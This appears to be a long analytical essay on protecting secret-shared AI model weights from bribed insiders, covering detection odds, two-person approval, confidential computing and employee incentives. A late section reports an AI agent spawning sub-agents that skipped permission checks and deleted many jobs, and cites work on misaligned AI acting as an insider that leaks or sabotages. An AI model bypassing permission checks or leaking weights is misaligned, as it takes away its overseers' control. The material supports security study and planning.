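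Events such as layoffs across the industry or a political cause that appeals to engineers everywhere can also affect both workforces at once. If nobody would take a bribe in half of all years, and each person would accept with a chance of 2 percent in the other half, the average is still 1 percent. But the chance that two hosts with five people each both have a willing employee in a given year nearly doubles, to 0.46 percent.

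Coercion is the most direct way to defeat independence. Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault took two managers. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families, forced the managers to cooperate and left with £26 million. If each manager had a 1 percent chance of helping thieves in an ordinary year, multiplying the two would have given a one in 10,000 chance that both would help. That calculation was useless because the same gang chose both managers and threatened them at the same time. Both worked for one bank, but a gang with enough people could do the same to employees of two firms.

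Bunn and Sagan also cite a database of thefts and other crimes in which conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10 percent of cases. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Most of the conspirators in the database could meet and plan together, which is harder for employees of rival companies, but an outside buyer can do the planning for them.

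Cutting headcount also has a drawback. Sagan warns in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites can backfire, partly because each new guard might be working with the attackers. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn agrees that guards do not succeed or fail independently, but replies that a very small team may not have enough people to put two on every critical task. A host that limited access to five people might have trouble requiring a second person's approval at night or during holidays.

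### What firm-level models leave out

*Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) reviews a large literature in which employees break the law for personal gain and against the owners' interest. It also cites evidence that companies are more likely to have convictions when their managers own less of the stock. Some researchers infer that owners, on average, don't benefit from such crimes. Mullin and Snyder think there are many exceptions, and their own model deals with crimes that profit the firm. Leaking a share of the model weights is a crime against the firm, since the host loses customers while the employee keeps the bribe.

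*Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) models the employer and the employee with separate payoffs and separate penalties. The employee can profit from an act that harms the employer and the public, such as selling confidential information. If the gain is smaller than the expected personal penalty, the employee stays honest without being paid to. If it is larger, the employer has to pay for honesty, and has to pay more as the gain grows. Past a certain point, the employer tolerates the act instead. A host with $20 billion at risk would pay a great deal before it reached that point. But Angelucci and Han assume that the employer knows how much each employee stands to gain, and a host doesn't know what a secret buyer has offered.

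An analyst who only wants to know the price of a share can account for much of what a firm-level model leaves out by changing the model's inputs. People have limited personal wealth, so the analyst can cap the loss at what a person could lose. The person who would sell for the least sets the price, so the analyst can use that person's stake and moral cost instead of the average.

A shorter horizon also lowers the employee's price proportionally more than the firm's. Suppose investigators who identify a leaker always take five years, the employee discounts the future by 20 percent a year and the firm discounts it by 8 percent. At q = 0.5, the firm's price falls from $20 billion to about $10 billion, while the employee's falls from $8 million to about $2.8 million. An employee who plans to leave next month has less to lose from dismissal and may be cheaper still.

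The term c can sometimes include motives other than money. An employee who believes that everyone should have the weights might regard leaking them as worth $3 million, so c is −$3 million. With a $6 million stake and q at 0.5, the bribe price is then zero. Threats work similarly, because they give the employee something to lose by refusing. If the employee with the $8 million price would pay $4 million to avoid what the buyer threatens to do, that price also falls to zero. But no value of c can represent an employee who has been tricked and doesn't know that the file will go to a thief, because that employee never decides to leak it.

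The firm-level model is harder to fix when the firm and the employee have separate payoffs. Replacing the firm's $20 billion loss with $8 million would give the right bribe price at q = 0.5, but the model would then be badly wrong about how the firm behaves. In the earlier example, better security cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. At q = 0.5 a firm pays for only half of its leaks, so the improvement saves an average of $10 million a year with $20 billion at stake, but only $4,000 with $8 million at stake. The model needs both the firm and the employee as players because no single loss figure fits both a firm that would spend millions on security and an employee who would sell the share for $8 million.

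A model of hidden actions also needs more players, because the probability of detection, q, depends on what other employees do. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker, and the supervisor and worker can pay each other without the owner seeing. In one extreme case, they always gain by agreeing on a false report, which makes the supervisor useless to the owner. A host that pays someone to check its access logs has the same problem. If a corrupt log-checker could cut q from 0.5 to 0.1, the bribe needed to get an employee to copy the share would fall from $8 million to $1.8 million. The buyer could then pay the log-checker anything less than $6.2 million and still spend less in total.

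Tirole argues that such arrangements are easier to sustain between people who expect to deal with each other for a long time. When the host grants stock that vests over many years, it gives employees more to lose, but it also keeps the same administrators and log-checkers working together.

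## The case that access controls matter more than incentives

An employee who cannot export a share has nothing to sell, however large the bribe. Many security engineers would therefore first set up a host's systems so that no single person can copy a share out of them, and only then ask how tempted each person might be. The bribe price calculated earlier assumes that an employee who accepts can deliver the file, and access controls are meant to make that assumption false. RAND similarly advises companies to write their security rules into software wherever they can, instead of relying on staff to follow instructions.

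### Requiring a second person

Multi-person approval is a rule that a sensitive action needs the consent of two or more authorised people. At the earlier host with five people, each with a 1 percent chance of accepting a bribe, the chance of finding one willing person was 4.9 percent. If exporting the share takes two of the five, the buyer needs at least two willing people, and the chance of that is

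1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴,

or about 0.1 percent. The last term removes the cases in which exactly one person is willing. Both figures assume that the five people's choices are independent.

| People with access | Chance that one is willing | Chance that two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |

The rule makes the risk at each host 50 times smaller with five people but only 2.4 times smaller with 100, so it works best when few people have access. With five people at each of two hosts, it cuts the chance that a buyer could get both shares from 0.24 percent to about one in a million.

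The rule has a much smaller effect on price. Two people at $8 million each cost $16 million, so the rule only doubles what a buyer pays for a share. Nearly all of the protection comes from the difficulty of finding a second willing person, which depends on the approvers being independent. Colleagues who approve each other's requests may be friends, or may approve by habit. Let h be the chance that a willing employee gets the second approval, whether from an accomplice or from somebody who didn't read the request. The chance of a leak is then 4.9 percent times h. The figure of 0.1 percent holds only if h is 2 percent. If h is 20 percent, the chance is 1 percent, and if approvers agree to everything, the rule gives no protection.

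A host can measure the habit part of h by having its security team submit requests that approvers ought to refuse and counting how many they approve. RAND recommends similar exercises to see whether employees report suspicious approaches. The 1 percent acceptance rate is a guess, and nobody has a comparably easy way to check it.

### Keeping the share inside protected hardware

A host can keep an encryption key in a device that decrypts data on request but never reveals the key. Staff can then use the key without being able to copy it. Confidential computing is meant to also protect the share in memory while the host computes with it.

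Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this works for whole models, and the same steps would work for a share. The host loads the encrypted share into a protected area of the machine that even the operating system can't read. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program running there and signs it, together with a newly made public key. In a procedure called remote attestation, a remote party can check this signed statement to see which program is running. If the fingerprint matches the approved one, a key-management system encrypts the decryption key so that only the protected program can open it. The program then decrypts the share, computes with it and sends out only what the computation requires.

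If all this works, a storage administrator has only an unreadable file, and an operator of the serving software can restart the program but not look inside it. The people who matter most are those who decide which program may receive the key and those who write and build it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key-management system. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider could technically use it to decrypt the weights. Running the system on the model owner's machine prevents the provider's staff from doing this, but the owner has to build a secure system and connect it to the provider over a network. Running it inside the protected hardware keeps the key away from both firms but is hard to engineer. The owner's machine also suits split custody because some of the owner's staff can probably access the whole model already, so giving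 those same people control of the keys to the shares need not create any new insiders.

The program is easier to check than a person. The white paper recommends that each party have access to the source code and build the program independently. If the build is reproducible, the results should match exactly, so a mismatch between the firms' copies would expose a hidden change made by a bribed engineer at one firm during the build.

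Hardware protection is weaker. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, but in 2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. RAND also noted that the versions on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, did not protect against physical attacks. Data-centre staff could therefore remain a risk even after software had blocked everyone else's access.

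### Limiting outbound data and recording access

Because a share is a very large file, a host can also slow copying by limiting how fast data leaves. RAND suggests, for example, letting approved researchers run any code they like on the weights but limiting each to 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. At that rate, one person would need 667 years to copy the 8-terabyte share of a trillion-parameter model, and all 50 together would need 13 years. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because compressed copies still work fairly well. With that tenfold margin, all 50 together would need 16 months.

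Split custody makes such limits harder to apply. An ordinary model server sends out little more than text, but hosts computing on shares must constantly exchange intermediate results. Llama 2-70B has 80 layers and passes 8,192 numbers from each to the next. At 8 bytes per number, one such exchange per layer comes to about 5 megabytes per token, and real protocols send more. At that rate, the legitimate traffic would equal the size of the share, 560 gigabytes, after roughly 107,000 tokens. A host could block every destination except the other host and check that the traffic matches the number of requests served. But it could not cap its total output nearly as tightly as a firm that holds the whole model, and its one open connection would lead to the holder of the other share.

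Logs don't stop anybody from copying a file, but they make the copying harder to hide. RAND recommends logs that staff can add to but not edit, and for stronger protection, a one-way hardware link that carries the entries to a separate network. These safeguards make a corrupt log-checker's help less valuable to a buyer, for whom it could be worth up to $6.2 million in the earlier example. If the model owner also receives the log, the checker can ignore an entry but can't remove it from the owner's copy.

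### RAND's five levels and the dispute over headcount

Most of these measures appear in *Securing AI Model Weights*, where RAND introduced its five security levels. Each level describes the attacks that a system should be able to stop, from those by amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. The definitions include insiders only from level 3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2.

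| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its rules on people and access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Changes to sensitive code need two approvals. |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | The company uses confidential computing where available. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours for review. |
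| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone. If staff lose a key, nobody can recover it. |

RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024. The levels are based on expert judgement, not measured rates of theft, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

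Experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease the conflict, because a researcher who can query the weights but not copy them poses much less risk. By that reasoning, the number of people who can export the weights matters more than the number who work with them, which may be far larger.

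The dispute matters less for a host, which has no researchers who need to study the weights. A host should be able to meet a target in the low tens fairly easily, even if a developer would find it hard.

### What laboratories and cloud firms say they do

Developers have adopted many of these controls. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models, in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic adds that holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour and that technical restrictions stop anyone from writing the weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

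The same report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 is supposed to withstand. Anthropic defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A buyer would look for these people. The exclusion was still in place six months later, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that it does not meet the higher bar and judges that no other frontier developer does either. It also redacts caveats on six of its ten listed controls, so outsiders can't judge how completely those controls work.

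OpenAI describes a similar approach. It requires several people to approve any access to unreleased weights, and it restricts outgoing traffic, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. It also keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never go online. Some staff found the restrictions almost unworkable, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, and the company later loosened them somewhat. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when unused. It did so because its own models were getting better at hacking, but the change would also leave a bribed employee with less access to sell.

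One incident gives the engineers some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors could run the model but took no weights. Nothing suggests that they tried to, so the incident is only weak evidence that access controls would stop a determined thief, but it shows that a firm can let people use a model without letting them copy it.

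Much less is public about the staff of cloud firms, and a dispute on the forum LessWrong shows how unclear their position is. When Microsoft joined Amazon and Google as a host for Claude, Habryka argued that an executive at any of the three could order a team to extract the weights from the company's own data centres, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand this kind of corporate espionage. An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in Anthropic's policy also covered people at partner companies. Habryka thought this definition would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access.

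The two were partly counting different things, since many people can get near a machine without having permission to read what is on it. Another participant pointed to AWS's Nitro system, which AWS designed so that its own staff can't access customers' data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. If AWS's claim also holds against physical access, no AWS employee can read a customer's memory, and it doesn't matter what bribe each would accept. If it doesn't hold, and 2,000 people could each export the weights alone, the headcount formula implies that at least one of them would almost certainly be willing to.

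Habryka was mainly worried about executives, and guessed there was a 6 percent chance that one of the three firms would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. Critics thought the legal and commercial penalties made that far less likely. Controls run by the host can restrain its administrators, but its executives can order those controls changed. Unless the hardware prevents even the host from accessing the weights, their owner still depends on the host's incentives.

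### Who controls the controls

Somebody has to write and update the access policy. Suppose that, besides the five people under the two-person rule, one administrator can switch the rule off. If that administrator also has a 1 percent chance of accepting a bribe, the chance of a leak rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent. The host therefore needs to apply the two-person rule to changes in the rule itself, and RAND's 24-hour wait gives other people time to notice and object. The model owner could be one of the required approvers, so that the host's staff could not change the policy on their own.

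Emergency access is a harder problem for most firms. A service may fail at night when only one authorised person is awake, and a firm that can't recover a lost key may lose its data for good. A firm that meets RAND's level 5 accepts these risks. They are unusually easy to accept under split custody, because the owner still has the weights and can issue new shares. With two-of-three sharing, the service can even keep running in the meantime. A host therefore has little need for emergency access to a readable share, and an owner could reasonably forbid it in the contract.

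Two hosts may also rely on the same contractor. In the earlier example, one contractor belonged to both five-person groups, and the chance that a buyer could get both shares was 1.15 percent. If each host requires two people to approve access, the contractor needs a willing colleague at each host, and the chance falls to 0.0016 percent. Multi-person approval therefore greatly reduces the risk from a shared contractor, provided the contractor can't alter the approval system.

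### What secret sharing adds to confidential computing

If protected hardware already keeps the weights from a host's staff, an owner might reasonably ask why it should also split them, because a model runs much more slowly on shares.

The main reason to split the weights is that hardware protection can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year there is a 2 percent chance of a flaw in one vendor's protection that lets an insider read the memory. Suppose also that five people at each host could exploit the flaw alone, and that each has the usual 1 percent chance of being willing to.

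| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a buyer could get the weights |
|---|---|
| One host with the whole model | 0.1% |
| Two hosts with shares, same hardware vendor | 0.005% |
| Two hosts with shares, different vendors | 0.0001% |

Sharing custody helps even when both hosts use the same vendor, because the buyer still needs a willing person at each host. Using different vendors cuts the risk by about another factor of 50 if the vendors' flaws are independent. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could tamper with a component before the vendor delivers it. If the hosts share a vendor, a single corrupt employee there might compromise both, and the second host would add little protection.

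These proportionally large gains are small in absolute terms, because the risk with one host is already 0.1 percent. Few owners would accept current speeds of minutes per token to reduce it further. They could instead split only the decryption key. A key is a few dozen bytes long, and the protected program needs it only at startup, so sharing it among several firms adds almost no overhead. Each firm would check the program's attestation before releasing its share, so no single firm could authorise a rogue program. However, the whole model would still be in one host's memory while it ran, and a flaw in that host's hardware could expose it.

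### AI agents with administrative rights

Some administrators at a host may soon be AI models. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that an AI model with authorised access can do the same damage as a human insider, by leaking, stealing or sabotaging. They write about US government agencies, where most rules on insider risk refer to "a person" and so may not cover AI systems. They caution that bad behaviour in contrived tests does not show that a model will behave the same way in use.

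The bribe-price formula barely applies to such an agent, which has no salary, unvested stock or fear of prison. Its stake is zero, but it also has no obvious use for $8 million. It might leak a share because its goals differ from what its developer intended, or because somebody manipulated it with misleading instructions. Access controls restrict it much as they restrict a person, but incentives hardly affect it.

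An incident at Anthropic shows how an agent can bypass those controls. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, according to ai.rud.is. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletions, since monitoring did not cover the employee's usage or the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents.

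Agents are easier to supervise than employees in some ways. A host can record everything an agent does and test it with thousands of fake requests before trusting it with a real one. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

But copies of one model are not independent. If a manipulative request has a 1 percent chance of fooling a model, two different approvers with that failure rate might both be fooled one time in 10,000, while two copies of the same model could both be fooled one time in 100. The same goes for two rival hosts that use the same model to run their systems. A host could deal with this by barring agents from exporting a share or changing the access policy, and by requiring a human to approve either action.

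## Whether a firm can pass its losses on to its employees

Even under the strictest access controls, a few people at a host could export its share of the weights, alone or in pairs. According to the argument from the equivalence principle, each of them is as hard to bribe as the firm itself only if the host can trace a leak to the person responsible and pass its $20 billion loss on to them. If we assume for now that tracing succeeds with a fixed probability q, the difficulty of bribing an employee depends on how much the host, with help from the courts, can make that person lose.

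### What a firm can take from an employee

Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which a firm pays for all the harm its employee causes and the employee is careless anyway. A careless employee has a 4 percent chance of causing $500,000 of harm in a year, and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. Care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so the firm wants the employee to be careful. But the harshest penalty the firm can impose after an accident is to withhold the year's wages.

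The employee will take the job only if it is worth at least $30,000 after the cost of care. The firm could therefore offer $32,323 for a year without an accident and nothing for a year with one. A careful employee would average $30,000 after the cost of care, but a careless one would average $31,030. Care costs the employee $2,000 and lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if an accident would cost the employee at least $66,667 in pay. A firm that offered that much would spend an average of $71,000 a year on wages and liability together. The firm tolerates carelessness instead, because that costs it only $50,000.

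Making the firm liable for twice the harm wouldn't change its choice in this example, because care would then cost it $76,000, compared with $70,000 for carelessness. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that extra liability generally does little to improve a firm's control over its staff, although it can push some firms to pay or monitor them more. Similarly, if a model owner doubles the penalty in a hosting contract from $20 billion to $40 billion, the host's storage administrators don't stand to lose any more than before.

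The state can often take more from an employee than the firm can. A firm that wins a lawsuit has to find the employee's assets, but an employee who faces jail for not paying a fine will borrow from relatives to pay it. In the example, a $100,000 fine on top of the lost wages is enough to make the employee careful. The firm has to raise average pay by $1,000 to make up for the risk of the fine, but it is still better off because its total cost falls from $50,000 to $38,000.

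A host would benefit even more, because leaking a share for money is a deliberate act. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that a firm doesn't have to compensate employees for the risk of punishment if they can avoid it by not committing the crime. The threat of prison therefore adds to the host's wage bill only through the risk of a wrongful conviction.

### The stake needed to refuse a bribe

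In the accident example, the employee was tempted by $2,000 worth of effort. A buyer of model weights can offer thousands of times as much. Leaving moral cost aside, the bribe-price formula gives the smallest stake S that outweighs a bribe B:

S = (1 − q)B/q.

The buyer needs only one willing person, so everyone who could export the share needs a stake this large. For a $10 million bribe, the amounts are:

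| Detection probability | Stake per person | Total for 10 people | Total for 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $990 million | $9.9 billion | $198 billion |
| 0.1 | $90 million | $900 million | $18 billion |
| 0.5 | $10 million | $100 million | $2 billion |
| 0.9 | $1.1 million | $11 million | $222 million |

The calculation goes back to Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which is about how to keep police officers and other enforcers honest. Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for an MIT course, gives a simple version. An enforcer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. An enforcer who takes a bribe b is caught with probability p and left with only v. The wage that just removes the temptation satisfies w − v = b(1 − p)/p. This is the same formula, with the extra pay, w − v, as the stake.

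Both versions assume that an employee who gets caught also loses the bribe. If the buyer pays into an account that no court can reach, the employee keeps the bribe B even if caught, and the required stake rises to B/q. For a $10 million bribe, that is $20 million at q = 0.5 and $100 million at q = 0.1.

### Paying more than the job is worth elsewhere

If a host pays each person with access a $10 million bonus after every four years without a leak, each person always has about $10 million to lose. The bonuses cost the host an average of $2.5 million a year per person, which comes to $25 million a year for ten people and $500 million a year for 200.

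The host may still find this too expensive. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a leak was 0.2 percent, and a leak would cost the host $20 billion if somebody traced it. At q = 0.5, preventing every leak would save the host $20 million a year, so it would pay such bonuses to at most eight people, and only if the bonuses stopped all leaks.

*The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (Shavell, 1997) explains why a firm's decision about paying above the market wage can differ from what society would want. The worst a firm can usually do to an employee is dismiss them. A nuclear power plant might therefore pay its control-room operator $70,000 instead of the market wage of $50,000, so that the operator takes more care to keep the job. The firm counts the extra $20,000 as a cost, but for society it only moves money from the firm to the operator, so it might be better if the operator earned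 $120,000.

The same is true of the host's bonuses. If a leak does $20 billion of harm, a 0.2 percent yearly chance of one costs society an average of $40 million a year, whether or not anyone traces the leak. The $25 million in bonuses is only a transfer from the host to ten people. Society would therefore gain from the bonuses, but the host would lose $5 million a year by paying them.

Shavell also identifies an effect in the other direction. Extra pay raises the price of the firm's product above its true cost to society, so customers buy too little of it. The best penalty for the firm can therefore be above or below the harm. He considers this mainly a theoretical result, partly because the state can punish employees directly and because a penalty above the harm would lead firms to overspend on other precautions. He also mentions that the state could subsidise the wages of employees who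 avoid accidents. A model owner could do much the same by contract, for instance by contributing to the bonuses of the people who can access its share.

Some evidence suggests that extra pay reduces corruption, but only under certain conditions. Olken's slides present a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospitals in Buenos Aires during a crackdown on corruption in 1996 and 1997. The prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15 percent while auditing was most intense, and were still about 10 percent below their original level after it eased. Hospitals that paid their purchasing officers more than the officers could expect to earn elsewhere got clearly lower prices only after auditing eased. This fits the formula, since a small stake is enough when detection is nearly certain and even a large one fails when detection is very unlikely. But padding hospital bills is very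 different from taking a single bribe worth decades of pay.

Arlen and Kraakman add that high wages do not deter employees who expect to lose their jobs anyway. A host should therefore remove employees' access before telling them they will be laid off.

### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

In Becker and Stigler's scheme, the employer can recover the cost of the extra pay by charging people for the job. In Olken's account, the entry fee equals the extra pay, so the employee earns only the market wage overall but still loses the extra pay if caught. In theory, the employer could then save money by hardly monitoring and charging an enormous fee. Olken notes that large fees would tempt the employer to dismiss people without cause.

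Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why firms spend heavily on monitoring but rarely ask employees for a bond, meaning money that the employee forfeits for misconduct. Even by a narrow definition, about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Dickens and colleagues doubt that employees' lack of cash fully explains why bonds are rare, because employers could at least take whatever money new recruits have as a bond.

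They find legal limits and morale more plausible. American and English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty larger than the harm done. Honest employees may also resent a bond as a sign of distrust and work less hard. Another obstacle is that the employer is tempted to seize bonds. Giving forfeited money to charity wouldn't solve this, because a manager could still threaten an employee with the loss of the bond to get longer hours or lower pay.

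The legal limit would matter less for a host. A court might not see a $10 million forfeiture as excessive beside a $20 billion loss, but it might object if the host took the same sum from an employee who broke a rule about copying files without leaking anything. The temptation to seize bonds, however, would be stronger than usual. A host in financial trouble could save $100 million by accusing ten people, each with $10 million at stake. If honest employees thought they had a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 million to a false accusation, they would want roughly $100,000 a year in extra pay. An independent arbitrator would reduce both problems.

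### Stock as a bond

Many technology firms already use something close to a bond. They promise employees stock that vests, or becomes theirs, only if they still work at the firm on set dates. An employee dismissed for leaking a share of the weights loses any stock that has not vested. Dickens and colleagues explain that courts usually treat dismissal as a legitimate business decision rather than a penalty, even if the employee loses deferred pay that exceeds the harm. Stock also looks like a reward, so it probably damages morale less than a demand for cash.

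The protection varies over time. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million of stock that vests evenly over four years. On the first day, the unvested stock outweighs a bribe of up to $4 million at q = 0.5, or about $440,000 at q = 0.1. After three years only $1 million is unvested, and these limits fall to $1 million and about $110,000. New grants or a rising share price can increase the stake, but a fall in the price reduces every employee's stake at once.

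A host could delay vesting so that employees have more to lose for the same yearly cost, but employees value distant rewards less. For someone who discounts the future by 20 percent a year, $10 million is worth $4.8 million today if it is due in four years and $1.6 million if it is due in ten. The four-year bonuses described earlier would therefore have to be about twice as large to deter this person from the start.

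Vested stock is much harder for the firm to take back. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026 (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Employees can generally sell their shares more easily after a company lists them, and once they sell, the firm would have to sue for the proceeds. Wealth may also make people harder to bribe, since $10 million matters less to someone who already has $50 million, but it gives them less reason to fear losing their jobs.

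Many of the people who work near a share of the weights have little or no stock in the host. Its stock plan normally covers only its own staff, not contractors. Data-centre technicians may work for a building operator or a maintenance firm, and employers tend to save large grants for people who are hard to replace. Suppose a technician earns $80,000 a year, which is $10,000 more than the next-best job would pay, and expects to stay for five years. Dismissal would cost them $50,000. The host would have to add stock worth 124 times the technician's annual salary to outweigh a $10 million bribe at q = 0.5, not counting prison. Removing the technician's access to the share would be far cheaper.

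### Fines, prison and flight

For people without stock, prison may be most of what they stand to lose. The US Economic Espionage Act sets a maximum of 10 years in prison for stealing a trade secret. If the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, the maximum rises to 15 years and the fine can reach $5 million. For ordinary trade-secret theft, the general federal rule allows a fine of up to $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater. After a $20 billion loss, the fine could reach $40 billion, which no employee could pay.

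A share on its own is a file of random-looking numbers, so a defendant might argue that it is not a trade secret. But the Act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors could charge an employee who knew that the buyer planned to combine the share with another.

Suppose an employee would pay $500,000 to avoid each year in prison. A 15-year sentence and a $5 million fine would then give the employee a stake of $12.5 million, if they could afford the fine. That stake would outweigh a $10 million bribe at q = 0.5, but only a bribe of about $1.4 million at q = 0.1. Few defendants can expect the maximum penalty. With a three-year sentence and no fine, the stake would be $1.5 million.

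For prison to deter, investigators also have to prove the crime, which is harder than finding something wrong. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent. The share of spending on the main items that went missing fell from about 28 percent to 19 percent. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were lapses such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft. Some misconduct also changed form, as officials' relatives became more likely to get paid work on the projects.

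An employee can also leave the country before anyone notices the leak. The Act applies to US citizens and permanent residents even when they act abroad, and to foreigners if part of the offence took place in the United States, but this makes little practical difference if the employee is in a country that won't extradite them. A government that wants the weights can offer protection, a house and a new job. Firms often reimburse managers' legal costs and fines, though Mullin and Snyder note that state laws forbid this for wilful crimes. Those laws don't bind a foreign government, which can promise to compensate its informant for any losses.

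The earlier employee had a price of $8 million at q = 0.5. Suppose the $6 million stake consists of $4 million for prison and $2 million for the job. An employee who escapes avoids prison and keeps the bribe, but loses the job for certain. If avoiding exile is worth another $1 million and the moral cost is still $1 million, the employee would leak for $4 million. Raising q would change this price only if it meant catching the employee before departure. Avoiding exile could be worth far more to someone with children in school or elderly parents, and the price would be correspondingly higher.

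Unvested stock helps because an employee who leaves forfeits it. Adding $10 million of it would raise the fleeing employee's price from $4 million to $14 million, whatever the chance of detection.

### Paying the people who watch

All these stakes depend on q, which a corrupt log-checker could lower. In the earlier example, the checker's help was worth up to $6.2 million to a buyer. A checker who also faces a 0.5 chance of getting caught therefore needs a stake of about $6.2 million, and the host needs someone to watch the checker.

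Tirole suggests why such deals tend to form among the people lower down. The employee knows what there was to report, and so knows whether the checker has kept their side of the bargain. The host can't easily tell whether a clean report is honest. The checker's reward can also be something other than money. Tirole cites a sociologist's finding that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their workers and gained a quieter workshop in return. A log-checker who overlooks colleagues' small violations to stay on good terms with them makes a theft easier to miss, even without intending to help a thief.

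Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment in advance to stop monitoring, rather than to hide what they have seen. They find that the employer can ignore this kind of deal if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Automatic logs may meet that condition if the person who checks them can't switch them off.

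Tirole's theory favours moving supervisors between jobs, bringing in outside auditors and replacing supervisors' discretion with fixed rules. Stock that vests over many years encourages people to stay, but the host can still move them between posts if vesting depends on staying with the firm rather than in one post. A host with only five people who can export its share has few posts to rotate them through, so it would probably rely more on outside auditors, whom the model owner could supply.

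### When a firm would rather not look

The host also has to want to find leaks, even though keeping good logs makes it easier to trace a leak back to the host. Arlen and Kraakman find this conflict in monitoring and investigation, but not in measures such as locks and careful hiring, which make misconduct harder without changing the chance that the authorities punish the firm.

In one example, a firm that doesn't monitor has five employees who break the law, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detecting each offence rises to one half, so it expects to pay one and a half fines. The firm therefore won't monitor, and a larger fine would give it even more reason not to.

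A host can also face a higher expected penalty after improving its security. Suppose it keeps poor logs, and the yearly chance of a leak is 0.2 percent and the chance that a leak is traced to the host is 20 percent. With a contractual penalty of $20 billion, the host expects to pay $8 million a year. Better logs cut the yearly chance of a leak by 40 percent, to 0.12 percent, but raise the chance of tracing one to 50 percent. The expected penalty rises to $12 million a year, so the host expects to pay $4 million a year more, plus the cost of the logs.

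Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high penalty that falls, but not to zero, if the firm monitors and reports as it should. The owner could set the penalty at $40 billion for a host with poor logs and $20 billion for a host with good ones. The expected penalties would be $16 million and $12 million, so the host would choose good logs if they cost less than $4 million a year. The owner would have to inspect the logs regularly, since it couldn't rely on the host's word after a leak.

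Such a rule also makes the host's threats more believable to its own staff. Employees can't easily see whether anybody reads the logs, and a host that says it will investigate every anomaly may prefer not to once one occurs. Employees have more reason to expect an investigation if the contract makes investigating in the host's interest.

A host has less reason to fear what its logs might show if everyone already knows that its share leaked. With two-of-two sharing, a complete copy of the weights on sale would implicate both hosts, unless the copy came from the owner. An investigation could then help a host identify the employee responsible without adding much to the host's liability.

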